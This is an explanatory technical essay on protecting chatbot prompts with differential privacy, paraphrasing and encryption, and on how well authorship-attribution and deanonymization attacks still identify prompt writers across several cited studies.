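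The names cast doubt on the topic result too. If "regulus" survives, a classifier can recognise *Harry Potter* almost without the other words, and fastText can use names it has never seen because it builds its word representations from character n-grams. Fernandes and colleagues also ran a topic classifier that used only positions in the embedding, where the missing names don't appear. With 50 authors, it fell from 36 correct without noise to 24 at ε = 10, about the same as random guessing. They attribute its unsteady results to the problems nearest-neighbour methods have in high dimensions, and with 20 authors it still got 15 right. But the surviving names are at least as plausible an explanation for fastText's 43. Deleting them and rerunning both classifiers would have helped settle the matter.

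Leaving words unchanged breaks the formal guarantee. If "alphard" is outside the vocabulary, a document that contains it is certain to produce an output that contains it, and a document without it has no chance of doing so. The ratio between the two probabilities is infinite, so no value of ε can bound it. The theorem covers only documents whose words all go through the noise, and these snippets didn't meet that condition.

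Habitual misspellings can also stay unchanged, since many would be missing from a list of the 30,000 most frequent words. A whistleblower's prompt might also contain an uncommon surname or the internal name of a project. A safer program would replace every unknown word with a vocabulary word before adding noise, but would lose some details that the user may want to give the model.

### Far outside the guarantee

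Even if we fixed the problem with unknown words, the permitted factor would still grow quickly with length. At ε = 10, it was already a 49-digit number for the four-word President and Chief bags. For two prompts about as far apart, but with 45 words left after stopword removal, the exponent is 45 × 10 × 2.8 = 1,260, and the permitted factor, $e^{1260}$, has 548 digits. For the 402-word snippets in the larger test set, the exponent at the same distance would be over 11,000.

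Reducing the factor for the 45-word prompt to 2 would require an ε of about 0.0055. The typical shift in any one direction would then be above 3,000, in a space where unrelated words are about 4 apart.

A huge bound doesn't prove that the protection is poor. We can judge the protection better by imagining an attacker who has both 45-word prompts, knows which words correspond, and sees the noisy positions before the program replaces them with words. At ε = 10, a single position would let this attacker pick the right prompt about 79% of the time. With all 45, the attacker would be wrong less than once in ten million tries. Replacing the positions with words and discarding their order destroys some of this evidence, but it's unclear how much.

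So the drop from 27 to 10 must come from the difficulty of matching damaged text to an author using only that person's other writing, and from the limits of one particular attacker. The drop may still help someone who wants to stay anonymous. But Fernandes and colleagues call this kind of evidence "ad hoc" when other obfuscation methods rely on it.

Earlier work on text has commonly used large epsilons because small ones tend to bury the meaning under noise in high-dimensional embeddings, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026). The paper's own system adds noise to vectors that represent a prompt. Even at ε = 75, attempts to reconstruct the prompt scored below 0.25 on a measure of overlap that goes up to 1, though this result, too, covers only the attacks that were tested.

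We also can't compare that 75 with the 10 in the fan fiction test. Fernandes and colleagues chose their version of word2vec because most other published embeddings are normalised, meaning that every word's vector has length one. No two words in a normalised embedding can be more than 2 apart, so a typical shift of 1.7 would do much more damage.

The test was also easier than real use in several ways. The task was to tell *Harry Potter* from *Twilight*, two very different topics, whereas a chatbot has to distinguish a request for help reporting fraud from one for help hiding it. The output was an unordered list of words, which most people would want turned back into sentences before sending it as a prompt. The attacker chose among at most 50 authors, and the right one was always on its list, while a provider might have millions of users and no guarantee that the right one is among them.

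That last difference favours the user, but a provider could use a stronger attack than the one tested. Fernandes and colleagues used a method from 2011, which is much weaker than today's attribution models, and did not adapt it to the noise. A provider that knew how the program worked could run each author's known writing through it many times and learn what that person's noisy text tends to look like. With a tiny exponent, this would gain the provider almost nothing, but there is no such assurance at ε = 10.

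## From noisy word lists to prompts a model can answer

A chatbot needs more than an unordered list of words like those from the fan fiction test. "Did the auditor warn my manager?" and "Did my manager warn the auditor?" contain the same words, so a model can't distinguish them without word order. Some parts of a prompt also have to be exact, and even a word with a very similar meaning can't replace them. A pension calculation goes wrong if a salary of 52,000 becomes 57,000, a program can stop working if one variable name changes, and a letter needs the right name at the top.

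Several methods try to preserve what the model needs, including word order, grammar and punctuation. These are also authorship signals, so a method that keeps them tends to keep some of the author's style.

### Replacing words in place

An obvious fix is to keep the words in order. Feyisetan and colleagues did this in 2020 with Madlib, which adds noise to each word's position in an embedding, as Fernandes and colleagues do, but puts the replacement where the original word stood. In 2021, Carvalho and colleagues introduced TEM, which draws each replacement directly from the vocabulary, favoring words closer to the original. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, class both methods as metric privacy for single words.

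For a whole text, the exponents add up as before, but the distance now compares words in the same position instead of using the best pairing. Two sentences that say the same thing in a different order can therefore be far apart, and the guarantee then does little to hide which one the user wrote. As with the word lists, the number of words stays visible.

Utpala and colleagues show a restaurant review before and after Madlib is applied at ε = 8. The reviewer wrote that they "thoroughly enjoyed my $8 (normally $12) cocktail". Madlib changes this to "thoroughly celebrated my $9) normally $14) cocktail", and changes the atmosphere from "one-of-a-kind" to "see-through". Both prices are now wrong, but we can still tell that the review is about a bar, and the original sentence structure is easy to recognize.

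*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) criticised this whole approach. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objections: the theoretical guarantees are weak, attackers can still identify authors, and both content and language suffer. These problems arise partly because the methods ignore context. A program that replaces "bank" without looking at the rest of the sentence can't tell whether "lender" or "shore" would fit.

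More recent figures suggest that the damage to prompts is serious. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, tested two later word-replacement methods, SANTEXT and RANTEXT, with the open model Qwen2.5-14B. On MMLU, a broad exam with four answer choices per question, the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 51% with SANTEXT and 38% with RANTEXT. Guessing would give 25%. SANTEXT still exposed 63% of the original tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads and writes) to the server, and RANTEXT exposed 57%.

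### Rewriting the whole prompt

Mattern and colleagues instead proposed paraphrasing the entire text with GPT-2, a small language model. Utpala and colleagues simplified this into DP-Prompt. The user's computer paraphrases the prompt with an existing model that needs no special training, and sends only the paraphrase to the provider. Paraphrasing can change the order, length and punctuation of sentences, so it can in principle affect every habit that stylometry measures.

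The noise comes from the way language models choose words. At each step, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score $u_i$ and picks one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. At a low temperature, the token with the highest score nearly always wins. As the temperature rises, the probabilities become more equal, so the choice depends less on the scores and therefore less on the original prompt.

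To get a guarantee from this, the program first clips the scores, which means moving any score outside a fixed range from $b_1$ to $b_2$ to the nearer end of the range. Suppose we swap the user's prompt for any other prompt. No score can then change by more than $b_2 - b_1$, so the top of the fraction changes by a factor of at most $e^{(b_2-b_1)/T}$, and so does the bottom. Together they change the probability of a token by at most the square of that factor. For a paraphrase of *n* tokens the factors multiply, which gives

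$$\varepsilon = \frac{2n(b_2-b_1)}{T}$$

This is an ordinary local guarantee, not a metric one, so a small ε would hide the subject as well as the author.

In practice ε is very large. For a paraphrase of 50 tokens, a total ε of 1 allows only 0.02 per token. The most likely token at each step can then be at most 1% more probable than the least likely one, so the output would be almost random. Fluent text needs many near-certain choices, such as "of" after "because" in "because of the delay". In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model can give one token a probability of 90% only if ε is at least 27 per token, or about 1,370 for the 50 tokens. Both figures are calculated here from the formula and hold however the scores are clipped. So no choice of temperature gives both fluent text and a meaningful bound.

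The proof also assumes that the model's training data didn't include the kind of private text it is rewriting. Utpala and colleagues admit that this may not hold for the public reviews in their experiments.

### How well rewriting hides ten authors

This bound is so loose that we have to rely on experiments. Utpala and colleagues used 15,000 film reviews from IMDB and 17,336 business reviews from Yelp, each set written by ten people. An attacker tried to identify the author of each review. To measure usefulness, a separate program classified each review as positive or negative. Both tasks were scored by F1, which combines how many cases a program finds with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1.

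One attacker trained only on original reviews. The other, called adaptive, trained on reviews rewritten the same way. This is a stronger attack, and the fan fiction test didn't include it. On unaltered text, the best attackers scored 0.99 for IMDB and 0.97 for Yelp.

When ChatGPT rewrote the reviews at a temperature of 1.5, sentiment remained as easy to recognise as before. The score of the attacker trained on originals fell to about 0.45 for IMDB and 0.25 for Yelp, but the adaptive attacker still scored about 0.89 and 0.73. It had well over a thousand reviews per author to learn from, and some of what it learned may have been each author's favourite subjects rather than their style. Still, a provider could have a comparable amount of text from a long-standing customer, and could use either kind of clue.

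The ChatGPT result has two further problems. ChatGPT doesn't reveal its scores, so nobody could clip them. Utpala and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can't store infinitely large scores, but that limit doesn't give a useful bound on ε. The user would also have to send the original text to OpenAI for rewriting. The researchers concede that this defeats the purpose and present the experiment as a demonstration of what a good rewriter could do.

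They therefore tested models small enough to run locally, with clipped scores. The table gives the IMDB results against an adaptive attacker that received each text only as a sentence embedding, a list of numbers summarising its meaning. This attacker is somewhat weaker than the ones above and scored 0.93 on unaltered reviews. Random guessing would score about 0.5 for sentiment and 0.1 for authorship.

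| Temperature | Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters): sentiment | Flan-T5: author | StableLM (7 billion parameters): sentiment | StableLM: author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 1.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

These models hide authors much better than ChatGPT did, but largely by losing the content. When the attacker's accuracy falls close to chance, so does the sentiment classifier's, and telling praise from complaint is much easier than answering a prompt. More capable local models would probably write better paraphrases, but the ChatGPT result suggests that a better paraphrase can also leave the author easier to recognise.

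Letting the model choose only among its 40 highest-scoring tokens, as many programs do by default, breaks the privacy guarantee, as unknown names did in the fan fiction test, because a token can be among the top 40 for one prompt and not for another. With Flan-T5 at a temperature of 1.5, this restriction raised the sentiment score from 0.53 to 0.67, but it also raised the adaptive attacker's score from 0.12 to 0.31. These runs used unclipped token scores.

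### Ten paraphrases instead of one

A severely damaged text can pass a test like this one. *DP-GTR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a positive film review rewritten as "!!!!!", which hides the author's identity and keeps the positive sentiment but loses the rest of the content. The paper tests its own method by asking a model to answer the rewritten question, which is much closer to what a chatbot user needs.

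DP-GTR first makes ten paraphrases of the prompt with a method such as DP-Prompt, then lists the ten most frequent words across them, excluding stopwords. Li and colleagues reason that a word that recurs despite the noise is either essential to the question or likely to identify someone. DP-GTR then picks the paraphrase that a language model scores as most natural and prompts a model to write a new question based on it without using the listed words.

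The last two steps use only the paraphrases, so they count as post-processing and don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Generating ten paraphrases does weaken it, because each is made from the same prompt and their ε values add up. Li and colleagues clipped the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, so that ε was 19.4 per token at a temperature of 1. One paraphrase of 50 tokens then has an ε of 970, and ten have 9,700. At that ε, the probability of producing the same ten paraphrases can differ between two prompts by a factor with more than 4,000 digits.

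In a test with GPT-3.5 on 200 five-choice common-sense questions, the word overlap between the original and rewritten questions was 50% with DP-Prompt alone and 30% with DP-GTR. Accuracy also fell, from 63% to 54%. On questions about scanned documents, overlap fell from 57% to 44%, and the answers got only slightly worse. The loss on the common-sense questions isn't surprising, because DP-GTR can suppress the words a question depends on. If a whistleblower asks about false invoices, for example, it will probably suppress "invoices".

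Li and colleagues didn't try to identify any authors, and word overlap is weak evidence about authorship. Someone can be recognisable from a text that shares few words with the original, as was the case with the reviews ChatGPT rewrote.

### The style that rewriting leaves behind

In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) measured 67 grammatical features in 9,691 web documents, from personal blogs to legal terms, before and after running them through two private rewriting programs. One was the GPT-2 paraphraser by Mattern and colleagues, which writes a new text from left to right. The other, DP-MLM, replaces each token in the original with one that suits the words on both sides.

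Both programs made texts more impersonal, though DP-MLM changed them much less than the GPT-2 paraphraser did. Personal pronouns, direct questions, and expressions of time and place became rarer, and conversational and persuasive writing moved towards the neutral tone of a report. The GPT-2 paraphraser also used "because" and "although" less often, and used connectives such as "since" and "whereas" up to two and a half times as often as the human authors had.

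The features that disappeared from Arnold's documents are also common in prompts, though the documents themselves weren't prompts. "I think my boss is faking invoices. What should I do now?" has personal pronouns, a direct question and an expression of time. A rewriter that turned it into "The manager falsifies invoices" would remove the request for advice while keeping the topic.

Such a change may not hide the author. Arnold didn't test whether it does, and says it remains unclear whether anonymity requires the loss of register (the kind of language that suits a situation). A shift that affects everyone equally would leave the differences between people in place. For example, if a program removes half of each person's questions, someone who asked twice as many as other people still does.

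Arnold also found that as the noise decreases, DP-MLM's output keeps getting closer to the original style, while the GPT-2 paraphraser's output stops getting closer much earlier. He attributes this to habits the model picked up from the paraphrases it trained on. These habits may help hide the author's, but they don't come from the noise, so that benefit has no formal guarantee. Some rewriters rely on this effect alone, such as the one in *I Am No One* (2026), which tells a model which of the author's habits to suppress.

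### Noise only where the secret is

Many users care less about their style than about the names and numbers in their prompts. *Prϵϵmpt*, a paper by Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes a program that protects these sensitive items and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The program runs on the user's own device, where a language model first marks the items. It then handles each one according to whether the provider's model needs the actual value.

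The model doesn't need the real name or account number to translate a letter or look up an order. The program encrypts these items but keeps their format, so a 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number, and then decrypts them in the model's answer. In a test with 31 questions about information in a document, GPT-4 answered all of them correctly with this encryption. It got only 71% right when random strings replaced the items, and 77% when the replacements had the wrong format.

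Ages, salaries and similar values are different, because the model may have to calculate with them. The program protects them with metric differential privacy, using the numerical difference as the distance. Suppose a user wants the probability of producing any given noisy age to differ by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7, between real ages ten years apart. The program then needs an ε of 0.1 per year, and noisy ages close to the real one are the most likely. If a prompt has several such values, the program divides ε among them, but a value that follows from another doesn't need its own share. For example, the program can add noise to the age and then calculate the year of birth from the noisy age.

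Metric privacy suits single numbers much better than whole texts, because a number has one dimension, while each word has 300. Accuracy still drops noticeably on questions about company finances, where GPT-4o's median error was 40% at ε = 0.1, 4% at ε = 1 and 2% at ε = 2, compared with zero for the original figures. Translations were nearly as good as without protection.

However, the method does not hide style. Its formal privacy definition only compares prompts whose ordinary words are identical, so it treats those words as public. If a prompt begins with "Whilst I've checked the logs", the provider receives that phrase unchanged.

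The encryption could even create a new authorship signal. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give each user one secret key, which always turns a given name into the same substitute. A whistleblower who mentions a manager in several conversations would send the same meaningless string each time. The provider couldn't read it, but could use it to link accounts, even if the conversations came through an anonymising proxy. A new key for every conversation would prevent this, but the program would have to keep the old keys to decrypt earlier answers.

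### Noise that the provider's model repairs

Batan Arachchige and colleagues want to protect sensitive details without having to find them first, since a detector can miss an unusual name or an internal reference number. Their program adds noise to every character except spaces, using a version of the coin-flip survey with 94 possible answers. It keeps each character with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+93}$$

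and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 at random. At ε = 5.5, about 72% of characters survive, and a six-letter word comes through undamaged about one time in seven.

The provider's model then has to repair the text before answering. In one example, it restores "cbrr/MpondenXe" to "correspondence" but turns "W_rlan", the noisy version of the surname Harlan, into "Halld". Common words are easier to guess from context than rare names and numbers. In a test on medical records at ε = 5.5, GPT-4o mini restored 70% of ordinary words and only 18% of sensitive ones. A second attempt raised both rates by only one or two percentage points.

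This reverses the usual arrangement, because the user is counting on the adversary to undo most of the noise. Only the parts that the provider's model gets wrong stay hidden, and how much that is depends on the model. Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B, both small models, and recommend setting ε against a strong one. A provider could also store a noisy prompt and try again later with a better model. If it has a staff list, it only needs to find the name that best fits "W_rlan".

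The method seems like a very poor way to hide style. The original experiments didn't test authorship, but function words are among the most common words in the language, so a good model should restore them particularly well. The noise also never changes the length of a word, so someone who types "cant" still sends four characters, while someone who types "can't" sends five. British "colour" likewise remains one character longer than American "color". The noise obscures each instance of a habit that doesn't affect length, such as writing "i" for "I", but the habit shows up over many instances, for the same reason that a researcher can estimate the rate of leaking from randomised answers.

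The noise damages exact numbers as much as it does names. If a dose of 50 mg becomes 5& mg, the model can rarely infer the second digit from context. Batan Arachchige and colleagues measured usefulness by how closely summaries of the noisy text resembled summaries of the original, so a wrong dose may barely change the score.

### Scrambling the model as well

Lin and colleagues avoid the damage by changing the model along with the prompt, which they call covariant obfuscation. In their system, AloePri, the client secretly shuffles the model's vocabulary, so that "manager" might become "violet". The client rearranges the model's weights to match, disguises the rearrangement with noise and further transformations, and uploads the altered model to the provider's servers. The client then sends prompts and receives answers in scrambled tokens, which only the client can translate back.

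The guarantee is a new variant called Rényi-metric differential privacy. It limits a kind of average of the probability ratio instead of its maximum, which suits noise drawn from a bell curve. The distance between two texts is the number of vocabulary swaps needed to turn one into the other. This measure ignores meaning, so swapping "manager" for "director" counts as much as swapping it for "banana".

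With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points, and attackers recovered less than 5% of tokens. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, one attack recovered 25%. The provider can't read the user's style or content, but each token always has the same substitute, so frequency patterns remain.

This can't help the whistleblower with a ChatGPT account, because the client needs a copy of the model's weights to scramble them. It is meant for organisations such as banks and hospitals that rent computing power to run an open model. The provider knows which client uploaded each altered model, so the system protects what a client writes but not the client's identity.

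### Why the epsilons can't be compared

These methods can't be ranked by ε, because the same value can mean very different amounts of noise. An ε of 10 replaced most words in the fan fiction test, but with character noise it would change only about one character in 240. In a rewriter with a 100,000-token vocabulary, an ε of 10 per token would cap each token's probability at 0.15%, so the output would be close to random.

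The first reason is that ε can apply to a character, a word, a token or a whole text, which is why Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider a direct comparison between character noise and Madlib misleading. Totals for a whole text aren't directly comparable either. At ε = 5.5 per character, a 300-character prompt has a total of 1,650, which looks worse than the 970 for a Llama paraphrase, but the two figures describe completely different kinds of output. In metric methods, ε also depends on how distance is measured, as we saw with metres and kilometres.

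Even methods of the same kind can have different values per token. At a temperature of 1, Li and colleagues calculate 19 for Llama, 39 for DP-MLM, 53 for DP-Prompt with a T5 model, and 176 for the GPT-2 paraphraser. These differences come from the range of each model's scores after clipping, so they don't show that GPT-2's paraphrases are nine times as revealing as Llama's.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues instead compare methods by results, plotting how many sensitive terms a model fails to restore against how useful the text remains. By that measure, character noise did better than Madlib. An equivalent test for authorship would adjust each method until the model's answers are equally good, then measure how often the same adaptive attacker names the writer. Of the methods in the table, only Madlib, TEM and DP-Prompt have had a test of this kind, by Utpala and colleagues, who measured usefulness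 by sentiment rather than by answer quality.

| Method | What it changes | Guarantee | What the provider receives | Is style hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madlib, TEM | Every word, in place | Metric, per word | Garbled sentences in the original order | Word choice partly, length and structure hardly |
| DP-Prompt | The whole text | Local, but with a huge ε if the text is fluent | A paraphrase | Partly, but an adaptive attacker still recognised most authors after ChatGPT's rewriting |
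| DP-GTR | The whole text, with recurring words suppressed | Local, with ε ten times as large for ten paraphrases | A new version of the question | Untested |
| Prϵϵmpt | Names, identifying numbers and sensitive values | Encryption for identifiers, metric for values | All other words unchanged | No |
| Character noise | Every character except spaces | Local, per character | Misspelled text that its model can mostly restore | Probably very little, untested |
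| AloePri | Every token, and the model itself | Rényi-metric | Scrambled tokens from a known client | Yes, apart from frequency patterns |

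## How much authorship survives in real prompts

Most of these tests used fan fiction or reviews, which are longer than chatbot prompts and usually stick to one subject. Pham and colleagues used real prompts. They extracted the human's text from two collections of conversations with AI models and tried to identify who wrote it.

The larger collection, WildChat, contains general conversations with OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025. It has no names, so the researchers treated each combination of internet address, browser and language setting as one person. Someone who changed browsers would count as two people, which probably makes the matching look less successful than it was. The smaller collection, SWE-Chat, contains programmers' conversations with coding agents, mostly Claude Code, from 2026. Most of these are tied to a GitHub account, so the identities are more reliable. The researchers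 removed usernames, project names, file paths and web addresses so that the task wouldn't be trivial.

They sorted each collection by date and treated the latest quarter as anonymous. The earlier three quarters served as the history a provider would already have under people's accounts. This simulates everyone switching to an anonymising proxy on the same day.

The attacks compare conversations using the character n-grams described earlier and embeddings from Google's Gemini Embedding 2. The simplest attack finds the most similar conversation on file and attributes the new one to the same author, unless the similarity is below a threshold. Other versions compare the new conversation with an average of each person's past conversations, or train a classifier on those past conversations.

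### One correct link is enough

Some people in the anonymous quarter have no history on file, so a good attack should not match them to any account. For example, if 100 people with a history and 100 newcomers all write through the same proxy, the provider sets its threshold so that it wrongly matches at most ten of the newcomers to an account, a false acceptance rate of at most 10%. The attack's score is the number of people with a history for whom it links at least one conversation to the right account.

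| | SWE-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| People | 146 | 25,357 |
| Conversations | 3,989 | 172,509 |
| Conversations per person (average) | 27 | 7 |
| Words typed per conversation (median) | 58 | 45 |
| People with a history in the test | about 30 | about 500–1,500 |
| Matched at 10% false acceptance | 50–75% | about 10% |
| Matched by random guessing | at most 5% | at most 1% |
| Clustering score | 0.45–0.6 | 0.4–0.5 |
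| Clustering score of naive methods | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 |

The SWE-Chat result is striking but rests on about 30 people. If the attack matched 15 of 30, the 95% confidence interval would run from 33% to 67%. The WildChat figure comes from a much larger sample, in which the attack left about nine in ten people unmatched at this threshold.

Several differences could explain the gap. SWE-Chat has far fewer candidates and almost four times as many conversations per person. Programmers may also work on the same project for weeks, so that their later prompts resemble their earlier ones.

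The false acceptance rate counts only newcomers, so it misses cases where the provider links a known user's conversation to another known user's account. Pham and colleagues note that, among the conversations their attack accepted, the first guess was right less often in WildChat than in SWE-Chat. A provider that acted on every match would therefore wrong more people than the 10% rate counts.

Embeddings clearly beat n-grams on SWE-Chat. On WildChat, n-grams with a trained classifier did as well as embeddings or slightly better when the threshold was strict. When the researchers withheld the most recent quarter or two of the known conversations and relied on older ones, they matched fewer people, though still far more than by guessing. Adding more history didn't reliably help, because it also added more people to confuse with the right one.

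The clustering score, BCubed F, combines two averages. One is the share of a conversation's group that comes from the same author, and the other is the share of that author's conversations that ended up in the group. A perfect grouping scores 1. The scores of 0.4 to 0.6 mean the groups were useful but contained many errors.

### Why rewriting the style barely helped

Pham and colleagues then applied two defences. The first, StyleRemix, rewrites text along chosen dimensions of style, and they set it to push every prompt towards formal language and the active voice. The second, a scrubber from the anonymous proxy service OpenAnonymity, uses a language model to replace the names of people, organisations, projects and places with placeholders, and to remove emoji, catchphrases and odd capitalisation. One example in its instructions changes "this rollout is mega spicy!!!" to "this rollout is challenging."

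Neither defence reduced matching by much. Both preserved the content well, according to a language model that rated preservation from 1 to 5. The scrubber averaged about 4.8 on both collections, while StyleRemix averaged 4.5 on SWE-Chat and 4.2 on WildChat. But the embeddings also reflect subject matter, and the scrubbed sentence is still about a difficult rollout. If the same person worried about a rollout in a conversation last month, the embeddings of the two conversations will probably still be close. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) similarly uses embeddings to guess which original text a private rewriter started from, since meaning may persist after the wording has changed.

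The scoring is also hard on defences, because they have to work on every conversation. Suppose someone has 20 anonymous conversations, each with an independent 5% chance of being linked correctly. The provider then has a 64% chance of linking at least one of them. A defence that halves the chance for each conversation only lowers this to 40%. This is the right measure for a whistleblower, because one conversation linked to a named account could be enough to expose them.

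A defence that Pham and colleagues designed themselves weakened clustering more than the other two did, but it made little difference to matching.

### A private rewriter on real prompts

In an appendix, Pham and colleagues also tested differential privacy on SWE-Chat. They used a version of DP-MLM, a token-by-token rewriter, that can change the length of the text. They set ε to 100 per word, so a 58-word conversation has a total ε of 5,800.

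The attack still matched about 40–50% of people at a 10% false acceptance rate. With so few people in the test, we can't tell whether this is a real improvement on the other defences. The defence more clearly damaged the text. The average rating for how much content survived was 1.6 out of 5, and more than half of the conversations got the lowest rating, "unusable".

A conversation can be useless to a chatbot and still identify its author. A chatbot has to work out exactly what the user wants, while the attack works if the text resembles that person's old conversations more than anyone else's. A few surviving technical terms might be enough for that.

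The test used only one setting of one program, DP-MLM, which doesn't offer the metric guarantee. We therefore can't infer from it how a metric mechanism would do on prompts, though the fan fiction test and the large epsilons in later work give little reason for optimism.

Tests on other kinds of text cover more settings. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 interviews about people's work with AI, chosen because an AI agent with web search had already identified the interviewees. They rewrote the interviews and had three agents, each based on a different model, try to identify the interviewees from the new versions. They also measured how much information about the interviewees' backgrounds and views remained.

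| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 (range over three agents) | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing names and other explicit identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 100 | 3–13 | below 60% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59% |
| AURA, best versions | 0–7 | 69–76% |

AURA, the researchers' own method, has no formal guarantee. It replaces details that could identify the interviewee with vaguer ones. It did better than DP-MLM at the settings that left enough information to be readable, probably because it changed the revealing details and left most other words alone. But in a prompt, the user may need help with those same details.

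In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their own rewriter with DP-Prompt on students' forum posts. Like DP-Prompt's inventors in their main experiments, they did not clip the token scores, so their comparison provides little evidence about the clipped version, which has a proper privacy guarantee.

### Word choice or subject

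*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) comes closest to separating how much of the matching depends on style from how much depends on subject. The study used 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users, with a median length of only 98 characters. Programs trained on 16 of each person's prompts were tested on identifying the author of a new one from a list of about 830 people. The true author was always on the list, which makes this test easier than the one by Pham and colleagues.

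| What the program used | Correct author named |
|---|---|
| Single words and word pairs | 63% |
| Character n-grams | 54% |
| Embeddings | 52% |
| Ten measures of style, such as punctuation and sentence length | 25% |
| Words and embeddings combined | 64% |
| The same combination, after a full paraphrase | 43% |

Random guessing would be right about once in 830 tries, so even ten crude measures of style contain a lot of information. Some of these measures also depend on the prompt's subject, since prompts about code or accounts tend to contain more digits.

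In Patel and colleagues' figures, the program still named the right person 43% of the time, about 350 times as often as chance, after a paraphrase that could replace every word. This doesn't support their conclusion that identity vanishes when somebody rephrases the prompt. Their claim that identity lies in the surface wording is also doubtful, because words carry the subject as well as the style. Someone who often types "thyroid" is easy to recognise by vocabulary, but this isn't a habit of style.

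The high scores may partly reflect repeated prompts, since someone who pastes the same template into every conversation is very easy to identify. Pham and colleagues removed many WildChat conversations that began or ended identically, because most of the matches between different users came from bots. Patel and colleagues chose the most active users and don't describe removing such conversations.

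Recognition was also much weaker when the author might not be on the list. With the threshold set to accept 1% of strangers, the word-based program recognised only 17% of genuine prompts.

### What a long history adds

The formal guarantee weakens with repeated use because the privacy losses add up, which is called composition. In experiments, rewriters without a formal guarantee also protect users less with repeated use. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) gave an attacker two sets of posts from each of 250 Reddit users and asked it to match the sets. With eight unaltered posts per set, the right user was always among the attacker's top eight guesses.

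Most rewriters treat each text separately, so a habit that survives faintly in every text can become obvious across a whole account. Ma and colleagues protect the account history as a unit. Their program summarises each post in more general terms, has a language model write several new versions from the summary, and discards the half that are closest to the author's style. It then picks the version *c* with the lowest value of

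$$L(c) = \alpha \, s_{\text{partner}}(c) - (1-\alpha) \, s_{\text{crowd}}(c)$$

Here $s_{\text{partner}}$ measures how similar the set containing *c* would be to the author's other set, and $s_{\text{crowd}}$ measures how similar it would be to the nearest sets by other people. α sets the relative weight of the two. The program searches for versions that make a person's texts less similar to each other and more similar to strangers' texts.

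For a single Reddit post, this method left the attacker no better than random guessing. The attacker scored 2.2, where random ordering would score about 2.4 and always ranking the right user first would score 100. With 16 posts per set, the score rose to 40 even with the better of the two versions tested. Two earlier rewriters, JAMDEC and KiP, hid authorship less well, with scores of 55 and 93. On blog posts, the attacker still ranked the right author among the top eight 61% of the time with 16 posts.

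Ma and colleagues acknowledge that topics, events and preferences can remain in the output. Their formal privacy statement covers only an optional noisy step that selects a summary, not the finished text. The method would also be awkward to use with a chatbot, because it compares versions of many texts before releasing any, and a user can't revise prompts the provider has already received. The user's software would also need other people's writing to imitate.

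Someone's history can identify them through its content alone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that relies mainly on what people say. A language model first turns someone's posts into a list of details, such as their job, city and interests. The attack then uses embeddings of these lists to find similar people, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and decides whether any is a match.

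In one test, researchers split each Reddit user's history in two, leaving a one-year gap so that current events wouldn't reveal which halves belonged together. Among 10,000 candidates, the attack matched about a third of users, with 99% of its guesses correct. An older method that compared which forums people posted in matched almost nobody, even when allowed more mistakes.

Another test used only discussions of films. With 90% of its guesses right, the attack found 3% of matches for people who had mentioned just one film in both halves of their data, and 48% for people who had mentioned ten or more in both. A combination of ten films is rare enough to help identify someone, even though no single film does.

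Lermen and colleagues also estimate that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find 9% of the matches with 90% of its guesses right. That requires a false match rate of about one in a million, but they measured the rate on only 5,000 profiles without a match. Even if none of those had produced a false match, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, in which case fewer than 2% of the guesses would be right. The results for large groups of likely matches are much better supported.

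These users had written hundreds of comments, which reveal more than most people do in a few prompts. But a provider may have years of a regular customer's conversations, including questions about health, work and family that the customer would not post on Reddit.

### Where rewriting works better

The rewriter in *I Am No One*, mentioned earlier, did much better at hiding authors. A small language model reads five samples of someone's writing, describes their vocabulary, tone, punctuation and text length, and then rewrites their texts to suppress those habits. On posts by ten bloggers, this lowered the attacker's F1 score from 66 to 26 out of 100. On reviews by nine people, the score fell from 77 to 21, or to 35 when the attacker had trained on rewritten reviews. Random guessing would score roughly 10 in both tests.

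In the same test, DP-Prompt at ε = 25 lowered the bloggers' score to 7 but made the text almost unreadable. At ε = 100 the score was 58, so most of the protection was gone.

The rewriter may not need a description of the author's habits to hide them. A version that only told the model to write neutrally did slightly better on the blog posts, scoring 24, though it lost more of the content. The rewriter also changes what people say, in one example turning an article "on human stupidity" into one about "human behavior patterns". Some of the fall in attribution may therefore come from blurring the subject, and the researchers suspect that the attacker was using leftover content.

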